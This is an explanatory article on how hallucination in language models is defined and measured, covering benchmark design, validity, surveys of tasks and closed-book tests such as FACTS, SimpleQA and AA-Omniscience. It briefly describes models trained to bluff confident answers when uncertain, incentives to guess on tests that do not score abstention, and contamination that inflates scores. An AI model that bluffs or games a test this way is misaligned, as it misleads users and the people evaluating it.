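# Which tasks are used to measure factual errors in language models, and what their results can show

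## What a test of hallucination measures

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, whose output reads fluently whether or not it is true. A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that has no support in whatever the researcher checks it against, which may be a document supplied with the request, the text the model learned from, or the world. Researchers measure hallucination by giving models tasks, such as answering questions or summarising articles, and counting the errors. They disagree about what counts as an error, so two published hallucination rates can measure different things.

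The word "hallucination" came from computer vision, where it was first used favourably, for filling in plausible detail that an image lacked. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) define it for text as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they call the standard definition. That wording suited the systems of the time, which mostly translated sentences or summarised articles and so always had a source. It fits less well when someone asks a chatbot a question without supplying a document.

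Faithfulness is agreement with a source text that the model was given, even if that text is false. Factuality is agreement with facts about the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a short document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document, "Mars" is the faithful answer and "Paris" is unfaithful, even though the games were held in Paris.

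### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

An older distinction sorts errors by their relation to the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They called an error intrinsic if the summary misused material in the article, and extrinsic if it added something that a reader could not infer from the article. One article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A summary that called him a "former London mayoral candidate" contained an intrinsic error, because it combined the article's terms into a claim the article does not establish. Another summary dated the election to 2016, which was correct but extrinsic, because the year appears nowhere in the article. Maynez and colleagues called such true additions factual hallucinations and thought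 them acceptable in a good summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic additions in the study were wrong.

Ji and colleagues define the same two terms slightly differently. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the source gives 2019. An extrinsic error is one that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a remark about Chinese vaccine trials in the summary of an article that never mentions China. Under these definitions, the error in the "former candidate" summary becomes extrinsic, since nothing in the article contradicts it.

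In HalluLens, a set of tests from researchers at Meta, Bang and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one as output inconsistent with the input. The definitions are meant to separate hallucination from factuality, which must be judged against an outside authority on what is true. Suppose a model's training data ended in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. "Tokyo" is wrong by then, but it agrees with the training data, so HalluLens classes it as a factual error and not as a hallucination. A fluent description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is an extrinsic hallucination.

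The redefinition has drawbacks. Bang and colleagues exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports, so a popular myth picked up from the web would not count. Outsiders can also seldom inspect a model's training data, so the HalluLens tests use stand-ins: Wikipedia, on the assumption that most developers train on it, and invented things that no training text describes. The two papers also use the same terms differently. The remark about Chinese trials is extrinsic for Ji and colleagues, but Bang and colleagues count additions that the input does not support as intrinsic. A published "extrinsic hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

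### An attempt at a single definition

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to bring these usages under one scheme. In their opening example, a model receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general question answering would call it correct.

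Their remedy is to make every test state three things. The reference world is whatever determines what is true, such as a document, a database or the state of a web page. The view is the part of that world available to the model. The conflict policy determines which source takes precedence when two conflict. Once these are fixed, each separate claim in an answer is labelled true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false.

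The count of hallucinations would change most for claims given the third value, unknown. Suppose a model invents a population for Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and the reference world contains no such figure. Liu and colleagues mark the claim unknown and do not count it as a hallucination. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, instead count all unverifiable content as hallucination to keep the standard clear, though they acknowledge that others disagree. Under the unified definition, many of the extrinsic errors in the older summarisation studies would not count as hallucinations if the source document were the only reference for truth.

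The definition also covers some errors that older definitions did not. If a model operating a web browser tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, that is a hallucination, because the action implies a false claim about the page. A poor plan based on a correct picture of the page does not count as a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues also exclude incentive errors, in which training has rewarded a model for confident answers even where it is uncertain. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with their formal rule, which depends only on the claims in the output. A false answer given as a bluff meets the rule as fully as one that reflects a mistaken internal picture, and a grader who has only the text cannot tell them apart. The scheme is more useful as a checklist than for diagnosing causes, and Liu and colleagues concede that splitting an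 answer into claims and ranking conflicting sources remain matters of judgement. They also conclude that a model can improve at faithful summarising and get worse at factual accuracy, because the two are measured against different reference worlds. This matters for every comparison between tasks.

### The four choices in a test

However its designers define hallucination, a test of it involves four choices: what to ask, what to treat as the truth, what form the answer takes, and how to score it.

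A hallucination test may ask a model to answer a question, condense a document, judge a statement or follow an open instruction to write. The model's answer may be checked against a reference answer, the supplied document, an encyclopedia or the live web, and can range from a single word to several pages. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (published tests with fixed tasks and a scoring method) covering all kinds of language-model abilities. About 46% used free responses for at least part of the test, 40% used multiple choice and 39% used short answers of a few words. Exact matching against a stored answer contributed to the score in 81% of the benchmarks, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) contributed in 17%.

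The scoring method can change a result more than the choice of model does. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its error rate is 20% of all questions but 25% of the questions it attempted. If it writes 100 articles, each containing 20 checkable claims, one of them false, its hallucination rate is 100% by article and 5% by claim.

The score of a hallucination detector, a program that marks the false passages in a model's output, can depend heavily on the unit and measure used to score it. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) scored one set of marks against human annotations made by character, word, named entity and sentence, using the usual measure for each. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00. Belikova and Rykov conclude that hallucination is best treated as a property of the whole configuration (input, output, available evidence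 and unit of scoring) and not of the model alone.

### One fact in five tests

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of factuality tests from Google with the same name. One item in the public part is the boiling point of triphosgene, a toxic white solid that chemists use in place of phosgene, a dangerous gas. The stored answer is 206 °C, and graders accept anything from 203 to 206. The range is sensible, since *Structural, Thermodynamic, and Spectroscopic Characterization of Diphosgene and Triphosgene* (Ringelband, Parker and Tambornino, 2026) lists the boiling point as 203–206 °C. The same fact could appear in at least five kinds of test.

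| Version | What the model receives | What counts as the truth | Form of answer | A possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book question | "triphosgene boiling point (°C)" | The stored answer and its range | A number | Correct, incorrect or not attempted |
| Summary | An encyclopedia page on triphosgene | That page | A paragraph | Supported by the page or not |
| True-or-false item | "Triphosgene boils at 206 °C" | The answer key | One word | Match with the key |
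| Long article | A request for an article on triphosgene | Reference works or the web | Several hundred words | Share of claims with support |
| Follow-up in a conversation | Earlier turns about related chemicals, then "And triphosgene?" | The stored answer and the earlier turns | A sentence | Correctness and consistency |

FACTS uses closed-book questions, which the model answers from what it learned in training, with no document or search tool. A wrong answer shows that the model did not recall the fact and answered anyway. If the scoring has a separate label for abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"), the test also distinguishes ignorance from error. It doesn't show how the model handles a document it is given, or whether it would state a wrong fact without being asked for it.

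A summarization test checks the model's summary against the page it was given. If the page lists 206 °C and the model writes 203 °C, the summary is unfaithful, even though the closed-book test would accept the same number. If the page misprints the figure as 260 °C, a summary that repeats it is faithful but false. The test can therefore detect a mix-up between figures on the page, such as giving the melting point of about 80 °C as the boiling point, but not an error in the page itself. If the summary leaves out the boiling point, the test shows nothing about how the model handles it, and a grader can find little to mark wrong in a vague summary. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues disqualify evasive answers in the part of FACTS that supplies documents.

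A true-or-false item can show whether a model accepts a false statement that somebody else has written, but only if the test includes false versions too, because a model that answers "true" to everything would get this item right. Random guessing also succeeds half the time, and Cheng and colleagues avoid yes/no answers in their closed-book questions because a model can guess them. A more serious limitation is that a model that recognises 206 °C as correct might not write it unprompted. The difficulty also depends on how far the false version is from the true one, since 20 °C is easier to reject for a solid than 216 °C.

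Writing a long article is closer to what many people ask of a chatbot, and it can expose errors in details that no question mentioned. But the model chooses which details to include, and if it never states the boiling point, the test doesn't show whether it would get it right. The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into atomic claims, meaning single checkable statements. The sentence "Triphosgene is a white solid that melts at 80 °C and boils at 260 °C" gets only the boiling point wrong, so its error rate is 100% if the grader treats it as one claim and one-third if the grader splits it into three.

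In the conversation, the user might first have asked about diphosgene, a related liquid that boils at 128 °C. The model might then give 128 °C for triphosgene too, an error it might never make if asked the question in isolation. A model can also contradict its own earlier output in a conversation, which Zhang and colleagues call a context-conflicting hallucination. Checking for consistency alone would miss a model that gives the same wrong answer, 190 °C, twice. When the final answer is wrong, the grader may be unable to tell whether the model failed to recall the fact or lost track of which chemical the user meant.

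### Construct validity and external validity

A model could pass some of these five tests and fail others even if the graders make no mistakes. Judging what each result shows requires two ideas from measurement theory.

A construct is a property that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with a person's height, which can be measured with a tape measure. A tendency to hallucinate is a construct, so researchers have to infer it from performance on tasks. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), drawing on the psychologist Samuel Messick, describes two ways a test can fall short. The test may leave out part of the construct, as a set of true-or-false items does by not covering what a model writes in its own words.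 Or the scores may depend on something else, such as lucky guessing or the ability to follow a strict answer format.

One way to check whether two tests measure the same property is to see whether their results agree. If a closed-book quiz and a summarisation test both measure a general tendency to hallucinate, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. If they don't, there may be no single tendency to measure, or one of the tests may measure it badly. An agreed definition would help, but Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions that benchmarks offered to be contested.

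External validity is how far a result holds for tasks, users and settings other than those tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a separate requirement. A closed-book quiz might measure recall of chemical data very well and still be a poor guide to errors in a chemist's report. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, never to the test by itself. The same score can be strong evidence that a model will succeed on more questions of the same type but weak evidence for any claim about open-ended professional work.

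Accurate results from two studies may not support a conclusion that combines them. One study might show that a model recalls boiling points accurately, and another that chemists catch most of the errors in reports they review. Together, they would not establish how many errors remain in a report that the model drafted and a chemist checked, because the first study didn't test reports and the second may have used a different model that makes different errors.

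The choice of questions also limits how well results apply outside the test. For the closed-book part of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflect wide user interest, favoured those on the least common topics, and kept only the ones that five strong, openly available models had all failed to answer correctly. This keeps the test hard enough to separate good models, but a model with a 30% error rate on it would probably make errors less often on the questions people ordinarily type.

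## Surveys of the research: which tasks are used and why

Most studies of hallucination in language models use a few kinds of task, although researchers could look for hallucinations in almost anything a model writes. Literature surveys, which collect and classify published studies, show which tasks these are and how the choice changed when general-purpose chatbots replaced systems built for a single job.

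### From source texts to open questions

The first studies dealt with systems that write a new text from an existing text or table. Surveys differ on which task came first. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, point to work on machine translation in 2018. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, point to a 2017 paper on data-to-text generation, in which a program writes prose from a table or database record. In both tasks, a grader could compare the output with the input.

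Ji and colleagues organised their 2022 survey of the field by task, covering summarisation, dialogue, question answering, data-to-text generation and translation, with a shorter account of image description. The source that the output was supposed to match differed by task. In one data-to-text example, a table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, but the generated match report gives their record as 18–4. In translation, "hallucination" usually meant output that was disconnected from the original, as when a Chinese sentence about Michael going to a bookstore on Thursday becomes "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore." In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the source was the earlier conversation and a passage of facts the system was supposed to use.

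Standards also differed by task. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers tolerated very little unsupported content in summaries and data-to-text reports but more in dialogue, because a conversational system also has to be engaging. The same invented remark might therefore count as an error in a summary but not in a dialogue.

Unlike research on the other tasks, most research on question answering took world knowledge as the source, according to Ji and colleagues. They described this research as at an early stage, with no standard definition of hallucination. Using world knowledge as the source became usual after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when people began asking open questions without supplying a document. By 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that research on large language models dealt mostly with conflicts between output and facts about the world. They suggest three reasons: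 earlier work had already covered conflicts with a source, factual errors are harder to study because no single authority settles every fact, and such errors do more damage in practice. Their survey selected papers for novelty, strong results or reliable methods, so their claim about what most research covers is an informed judgement rather than a count.

### What the surveys count

In the surveys that give counts, the older tasks are still in use. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) looked for studies in which people, not software, judged whether a text contained hallucinations. They searched 12,418 papers published between 2019 and 2024 in nine language-processing conferences and journals, and found 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation. They ranked these by how often the terms appeared, checked the top 150 by hand and kept 61 papers,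 which reported 64 evaluations.

Summarisation accounted for 31 of the 64 evaluations (48%), data-to-text generation for nine (14%), and dialogue and question answering for six each (9%). Only seven papers checked the output against knowledge from outside the input, even though 49 of the evaluations came from 2023 or 2024, after chatbots had made open-ended questions common. Schmidtová and colleagues attribute the small number of outside checks partly to the tasks, since people who study summaries normally compare them with the original. It is also easier to ask a grader to read one article than to search for outside evidence.

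Question answering is prominent among datasets that test general factuality. Qi and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews, and searched a bibliographic database and major conference proceedings for work from January 2020 to July 2025. They found 105 automatic evaluation methods, 77.1% of them aimed at large language models. Of the 16 datasets they list as task-specific, 12 concern summarisation and two concern dialogue. Of the 16 they list as tests of general factuality, nine consist wholly or partly of question answering.

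A larger collection, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, is an undated survey without named authors that covers 81 datasets for detecting hallucinations. It has four categories. Question answering and fact verification (judging whether statements are true) are the two largest. The others are multimodal tests, which involve images, and specialised tests of abilities such as staying in character during role-play. A diagram of the main datasets has 68 entries:

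| Category | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 23 | 34% |
| Fact verification | 19 | 28% |
| Multimodal | 15 | 22% |
| Specialised | 11 | 16% |

These shares are rough. Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, appears under three names, and XSum, a summarisation dataset, is listed under fact verification. Summarisation and dialogue don't have their own categories, so the diagram can't show how common they are. The survey calls its datasets "prominent" without explaining how they were selected. It also lists 1,000 questions for TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, but Qi and colleagues list 817.

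The most recent audit, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), examines definitions more than tasks. It reviewed 91 papers about text that had "hallucination" in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Most measured a single error rate, without separating confident errors from answers in which the model expressed doubt. Of 24 first authors who answered a questionnaire, 23 thought researchers should separate the two, but only four said their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 audit by Narayanan Venkit and others, which found that the share of papers defining the term at all had fallen steadily since 2021.

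Selecting papers by title leaves out the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, because its title refers to "short-form factuality" instead of using the search term. Qi and colleagues searched more broadly, also including "factuality" and "faithfulness".

Summarisation is the most common task in studies with human graders, and question answering is the most common in datasets for general factuality, so no single figure for question answering's share would be meaningful. Dialogue is a small part of the two counts that report it separately.

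### Why researchers choose these tasks

Five reasons help explain these choices. Two of them, cheap grading and existing data, are convenient but don't make a test more valid. A third, resemblance to real use, concerns validity. The other two, a known right answer and scores that stay comparable over time, involve both convenience and validity.

A valid score requires some kind of reference to check the answer against. Free-form writing has no fixed reference, so Zhang and colleagues consider it hard to check automatically. A known answer also allows finer measurement. Kim and colleagues put the same question to a model in many different wordings. If any version produces the right answer, they conclude that the model can retrieve the fact, but unreliably. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation and infer that the fact is probably missing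 or cannot be retrieved. About ten rewordings were enough to give stable labels. Because the method requires knowing the right answer in advance, it suits short questions far better than essays.

The drawback is that researchers come to favour questions with settled answers, such as "Do I need ID to vote in Arizona?", whose answer is set by election law. This leaves less room for questions without a settled answer yet, such as what is causing a patient's joint pain and morning stiffness, where a doctor may have to keep several diagnoses open until test results arrive. Some settled answers also change over time. FreshQA, a test of current knowledge, labels questions by whether their answers change quickly, slowly or never.

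Short answers and true-or-false labels are easy to grade because a program can compare them with a key, so researchers can ask thousands of questions and get a precise score. The work a test requires also affects whether it gets built. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties a good benchmark for hallucination detectors should have and finds no existing benchmark with all of them. One of the two largest gaps is a shortage of tests with long source documents, which exists partly because length makes the answers hard for people to annotate.

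Judge models have loosened this constraint because they can grade both long and short answers. On the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, a basic judge model was competitive with specialised detectors, although all of them could still improve considerably. A researcher who uses a judge model to save money has to find out how often it is wrong.

The data used to study hallucination often predates research on the problem. Qi and colleagues point out that the common summarisation datasets were not designed for this research. Researchers labelled errors in summaries that systems had produced for other purposes, and later studies reused the labelled examples. For example, *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, describes a 2021 dataset containing 2,000 summaries adapted from the work of Maynez and colleagues. The experiments in *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) cover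 only question answering and summarisation, and use summaries from SummEval, a dataset published in 2020.

Reusing existing datasets saves labour and lets researchers compare a new detector with older ones. But the SummEval summaries come from systems available in 2020, and a detector that catches their mistakes might miss the subtler mistakes of current models. *SHAM-Bench* includes several datasets each for summarisation and question answering, so that users can see when a detector works on one dataset but fails on another. Its six tasks are open questions, questions about a supplied text, data-to-text generation, biographies, summarisation and translation. The 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues covers all of these except biographies.

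Keeping a test fixed lets researchers compare scores over time, provided that the test continues to measure the same thing. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks chosen as representative and lists contamination among the main problems. Contamination happens when test questions enter a model's training data and inflate its score. A test can also become too easy. Models soon passed the human score on GLUE, a 2018 set of nine English language tasks, and in 2019 researchers introduced a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Writing new questions avoids both problems, but a change in the score might then reflect the questions rather than the models.

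Competition can distort comparisons between models even when the test questions stay secret. Norman and colleagues describe the 2015 ImageNet contest in image recognition, in which one team submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. With that many attempts, a team can pick the model that happens to suit the test.

The last reason, resemblance to real use, matters most for external validity. People do ask chatbots questions and have them summarise documents, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* lists closeness to practical use as an advantage of question answering over fact verification. But the resemblance varies a lot. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains queries people typed into a search engine, which may differ from what they ask a chatbot. FactBench comes closer, with 1,000 prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations. To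 establish whether such collections represent ordinary use, a researcher has to compare them with studies of what people use chatbots for.

### The case for domain-specific tests

Norman and colleagues argue that general tests are a poor guide to errors in specialist work. They want benchmarks to be repeatable, open and "domain-contextualized". Developers should be able to run a test repeatedly while building a model, without submitting every version to a public leaderboard. The questions, code and scores should be public so that others can check and extend them. Experts in the field should help from the start, because machine-learning researchers may not know what matters in medicine or election law. Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement made without qualification that a competent expert judges incoherent, false or unverified.

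Their case study used 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. A political consultant with a doctorate in political science helped write the voting questions and answered them. The research team wrote the medical questions from public material, and a physician answered them. The team then gave all 64 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and scored the human and model answers with 12 automatic measures.

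In medicine, the physician's answers received a considerably worse overall hallucination score than the model's, mainly because they contained more factual claims, with a density score of 14.93 against 4.97 for the model. They also scored zero for references to supporting evidence, where the model scored 1.78. When the researchers asked the physician what source he would cite, he named medical school. Doctors don't normally cite studies when they talk to patients, so the measures penalised him for following normal practice.

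The study is good evidence that a scoring method can fail when it moves to a new field, but weaker evidence for the full proposal. None of the 12 measures records whether an answer was correct, and the study did not compare an expert-built test with a general one. The two fields differed in how early the expert became involved and in how professionals speak, so the results cannot show which difference mattered. Some domain tests already existed when Norman and colleagues wrote. They mention a second version of HaluEval, a large collection of labelled answers, that covers biomedicine, finance, science and education. Qi and colleagues list others for medicine, law, chemistry and traffic incidents.

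Defenders of general tests can reply that a common set of questions allows comparison. If a hospital and an election office each write their own test, a model with a 5% error rate on one is not necessarily more reliable than a model with an 8% error rate on the other. This objection is sound against private tests but weaker against the shared ones that Norman and colleagues propose, because every developer could run the same medical test and the scores would rank models on medicine. Separate domain tests cannot provide a single overall ranking, but a hospital would find such a ranking useful only if models that do well on general questions also do well on medical ones.

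Norman and colleagues also answer the objection that expertise costs too much. Specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour, but that is little compared with the cost of training a model, and many teams can reuse the same questions for years. This argument is more convincing for anatomy than for their voting examples, since early-voting dates change with each election and somebody has to update the answers. They doubt that companies will pay for this work, because a company that funds a public test also helps its competitors.

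Publishing a test's questions can make comparisons between models less fair, because the questions can enter the training data of later models. Ni and colleagues warn about this contamination. Test designers can publish some questions and withhold the rest, but then outsiders cannot check the withheld questions for mistakes.

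## Short factual questions answered from memory

Closed-book questions are easy to grade, and mistakes on them can't come from a misread document or a poor search result. But the error rate depends heavily on which questions the designers kept and on how the scoring treats answers such as "I don't know."

### How researchers build a closed-book test

FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, is named after a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model remembers. Cheng and colleagues drew the questions from topics that interest many users, and many of the questions they kept read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Kevin Abstract is an American rapper).

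A language model then screened the questions. Each had to ask for a single fact with one unambiguous answer, such as a name, place or number, and the answer could not change over time. The question "Who is the US president?" would therefore need a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?"

Cheng and colleagues got provisional answers by giving the questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, with search switched on. They kept a question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer. Most developers are thought to train on Wikipedia, so a model that gets such a question wrong has probably failed to recall a fact that was in its training data.

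A filter then made the test hard by removing every question that any of the five openly available models answered correctly without search. Three people independently checked each remaining question and answer against the web and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. Questions without such a page were dropped. If a small change could fix a faulty question, a checker proposed it and another person decided whether to accept it. The finished test has 2,104 questions, half of them public and half private.

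The five models' answers were graded against Gemini's provisional answer before anyone had checked it. If Gemini was wrong and one of the five was right, the question stayed in. A human checker might then have corrected the stored answer, leaving a question that one of the five could answer and making the test slightly easier than its description implies.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades each answer three times, as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. "Unknown" means the grader couldn't determine whether the answer matches the stored one. Because Gemini models are also ranked on the leaderboard, Cheng and colleagues compared this grader with a panel of models from three companies, and both produced the same ranking. The comparison doesn't address Gemini's part in choosing the questions, which could bias the test towards facts that Google's models handle well.

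### What the filter does to the error rate

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models in late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 76.4% of its answers correct, and Grok 4 Fast did worst, with 15.7%. Because of the filter, neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would answer ordinary questions correctly.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the designers start with 10,000 questions and discard the 9,000 that at least one of the five filter models answers correctly, leaving 1,000 for the test. A new model then gets 2% of the discarded questions wrong (180 errors) and 40% of the remaining ones (400 errors). Its error rate is 5.8% on the original collection and 40% on the test. If the designers had used five stronger models as the filter, they might have kept only 500 questions, of which the new model gets 300 wrong. The published error rate for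 the same model would then be 60%.

Keeping the questions that models answer correctly doesn't by itself make a test's error rate realistic. For PreciseWikiQA, the short-question part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 questions from Wikipedia and kept those that models got right. They sorted pages into ten bands by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links, and took 500 pages from each band. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a wrong answer to 45% of the questions it attempted. The rate is probably this high because obscure pages contributed as many questions as prominent ones, which is unlikely to match what people ask. An estimate for ordinary use would need a random sample of real questions, with common ones counted as often as people ask them.

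The filter also affects comparisons between models. A model with the same gaps in knowledge as the filter models will do worse on the remaining questions than an equally knowledgeable model with different gaps. Partly for this reason, Cheng and colleagues chose openly available models for the filter, since they planned to rank only commercial ones.

### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, was one of two older question sets that dominated this kind of testing for several years. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released it in 2021. Bang and colleagues regard it as a test of factuality, not hallucination, because a wrong answer often repeats a falsehood from the training data. They also found that some of its reference answers were wrong, that others depended on the date, and that its questions had entered training data. TruthfulQA also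 has a multiple-choice form, which tests recognition instead of recall.

Newer sets reuse its questions. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) translated some of them into Arabic and combined them with questions written by Arabic speakers. They tested the collection on several models, kept the questions most likely to cause hallucinations, and later added others that they had not tested on any model. An error rate on the resulting 827 questions therefore combines results from filtered and unfiltered questions.

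*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA. The writer of each question looked at four answers from OpenAI models and continued only if at least one was wrong. This filter is weaker than the one in FACTS, where all five models had to fail. A second person then answered the question independently, and the designers kept it only if the two people agreed. A third person answered 1,000 of the 4,326 questions, and the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the set was faulty. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%.

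A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found that 119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or discarded questions whose sources disagreed. They also replaced some exact figures with ranges. Under the old grading, a model that gave the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 as 8,333 was marked wrong because the stored answer was 8,282, a difference of less than 1%.

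As they revised the test, Haas and colleagues tracked the score of a single, unchanged model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score is the F1, an average that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They first repaired the answer key by resolving the conflicting sources and adding the ranges, which raised the score from 54.0 to 58.4. Finally, to keep the test difficult, they discarded 73 questions that a group of leading models had all answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6.

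The results also fit the idea that a filter lowers some models' scores more than others'. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick out hard questions. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and two later Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while GPT-5 scored 1.8 points higher. This evidence is only suggestive, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just 1.4 points lower and the other repairs also changed the mix of questions.

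Newer models score higher on the set. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% correct for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contamination may explain some high scores. Epoch AI, a research group that ran the test itself, suspects one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, of having trained on the data, according to its results page, *SimpleQA Verified*.

Haas and colleagues also found that models with access to search tools scored close to 100% in 2025. The errors in the main results are therefore failures of memory. They don't reliably predict the errors of a chatbot that looks things up, because it may get nearly all of these questions right and make different mistakes elsewhere.

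### Three error rates from one set of answers

Some models decline many more questions than others, so the phrase "hallucination rate" is ambiguous even within one test. The table gives results for seven of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested on FACTS Parametric. They reported the shares of correct and declined answers. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus those two shares, and is approximate because it includes the few answers that the grader marked as unknown.

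| Model | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong, as % of all questions | Wrong, as % of questions attempted | Wrong, as % of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22 | 22 | 94 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41 | 42 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31 | 36 | 70 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2 | 29.9 | 37 | 53 | 55 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3 | 45.1 | 35 | 63 | 43 |
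| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16 | 50 | 20 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7 | 14.4 | 70 | 82 | 83 |

The ranking of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5 mini, by error rate depends on which questions are counted. Out of every 100 questions, o3 gets about 57 right and 41 wrong and declines two, while GPT-5 mini gets 16 right and 16 wrong and declines 68. GPT-5 mini has the lower error rate over all questions (16% against 41%) but the higher one over the questions each model attempted (about 50% against 42%). Of the questions that each model failed to answer correctly, GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to about 20% and o3 to about 96%, and they declined the rest.

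Wrong answers as a share of all questions show how many false answers a system will give to a fixed list of questions. Wrong answers as a share of attempts show how likely an answer the system has already given is to be false. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show what a model does when it lacks the right answer. In that case, o3 almost always gives a wrong one, while GPT-5 mini usually declines.

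That last measure can rise as a model learns more, even if it makes no new errors. For example, a model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 has a rate of 50%. If a new version makes the same 25 errors but correctly answers 20 of the questions the old one declined, only five declined questions remain and the rate rises to 83%. This partly explains why Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in the table, has the second-highest figure in the last column.

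Grok 4 Fast gives more than four times as many false answers as GPT-5 mini, but a test with no separate label for declined answers would hide this difference. It would show only that GPT-5 mini is right 16% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 15.7%, so the two would look equally bad. Developers who train models to do well on such a test have a reason to make them guess.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience*, the most closely watched current test of this type, uses the last of these denominators for its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. According to Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), an automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and repairs or removes unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness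 of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revised question specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The designers also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

Before each question, the model receives an instruction to answer only if it is confident. A judge model then gives one of four grades. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Two of the published measures are:

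- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

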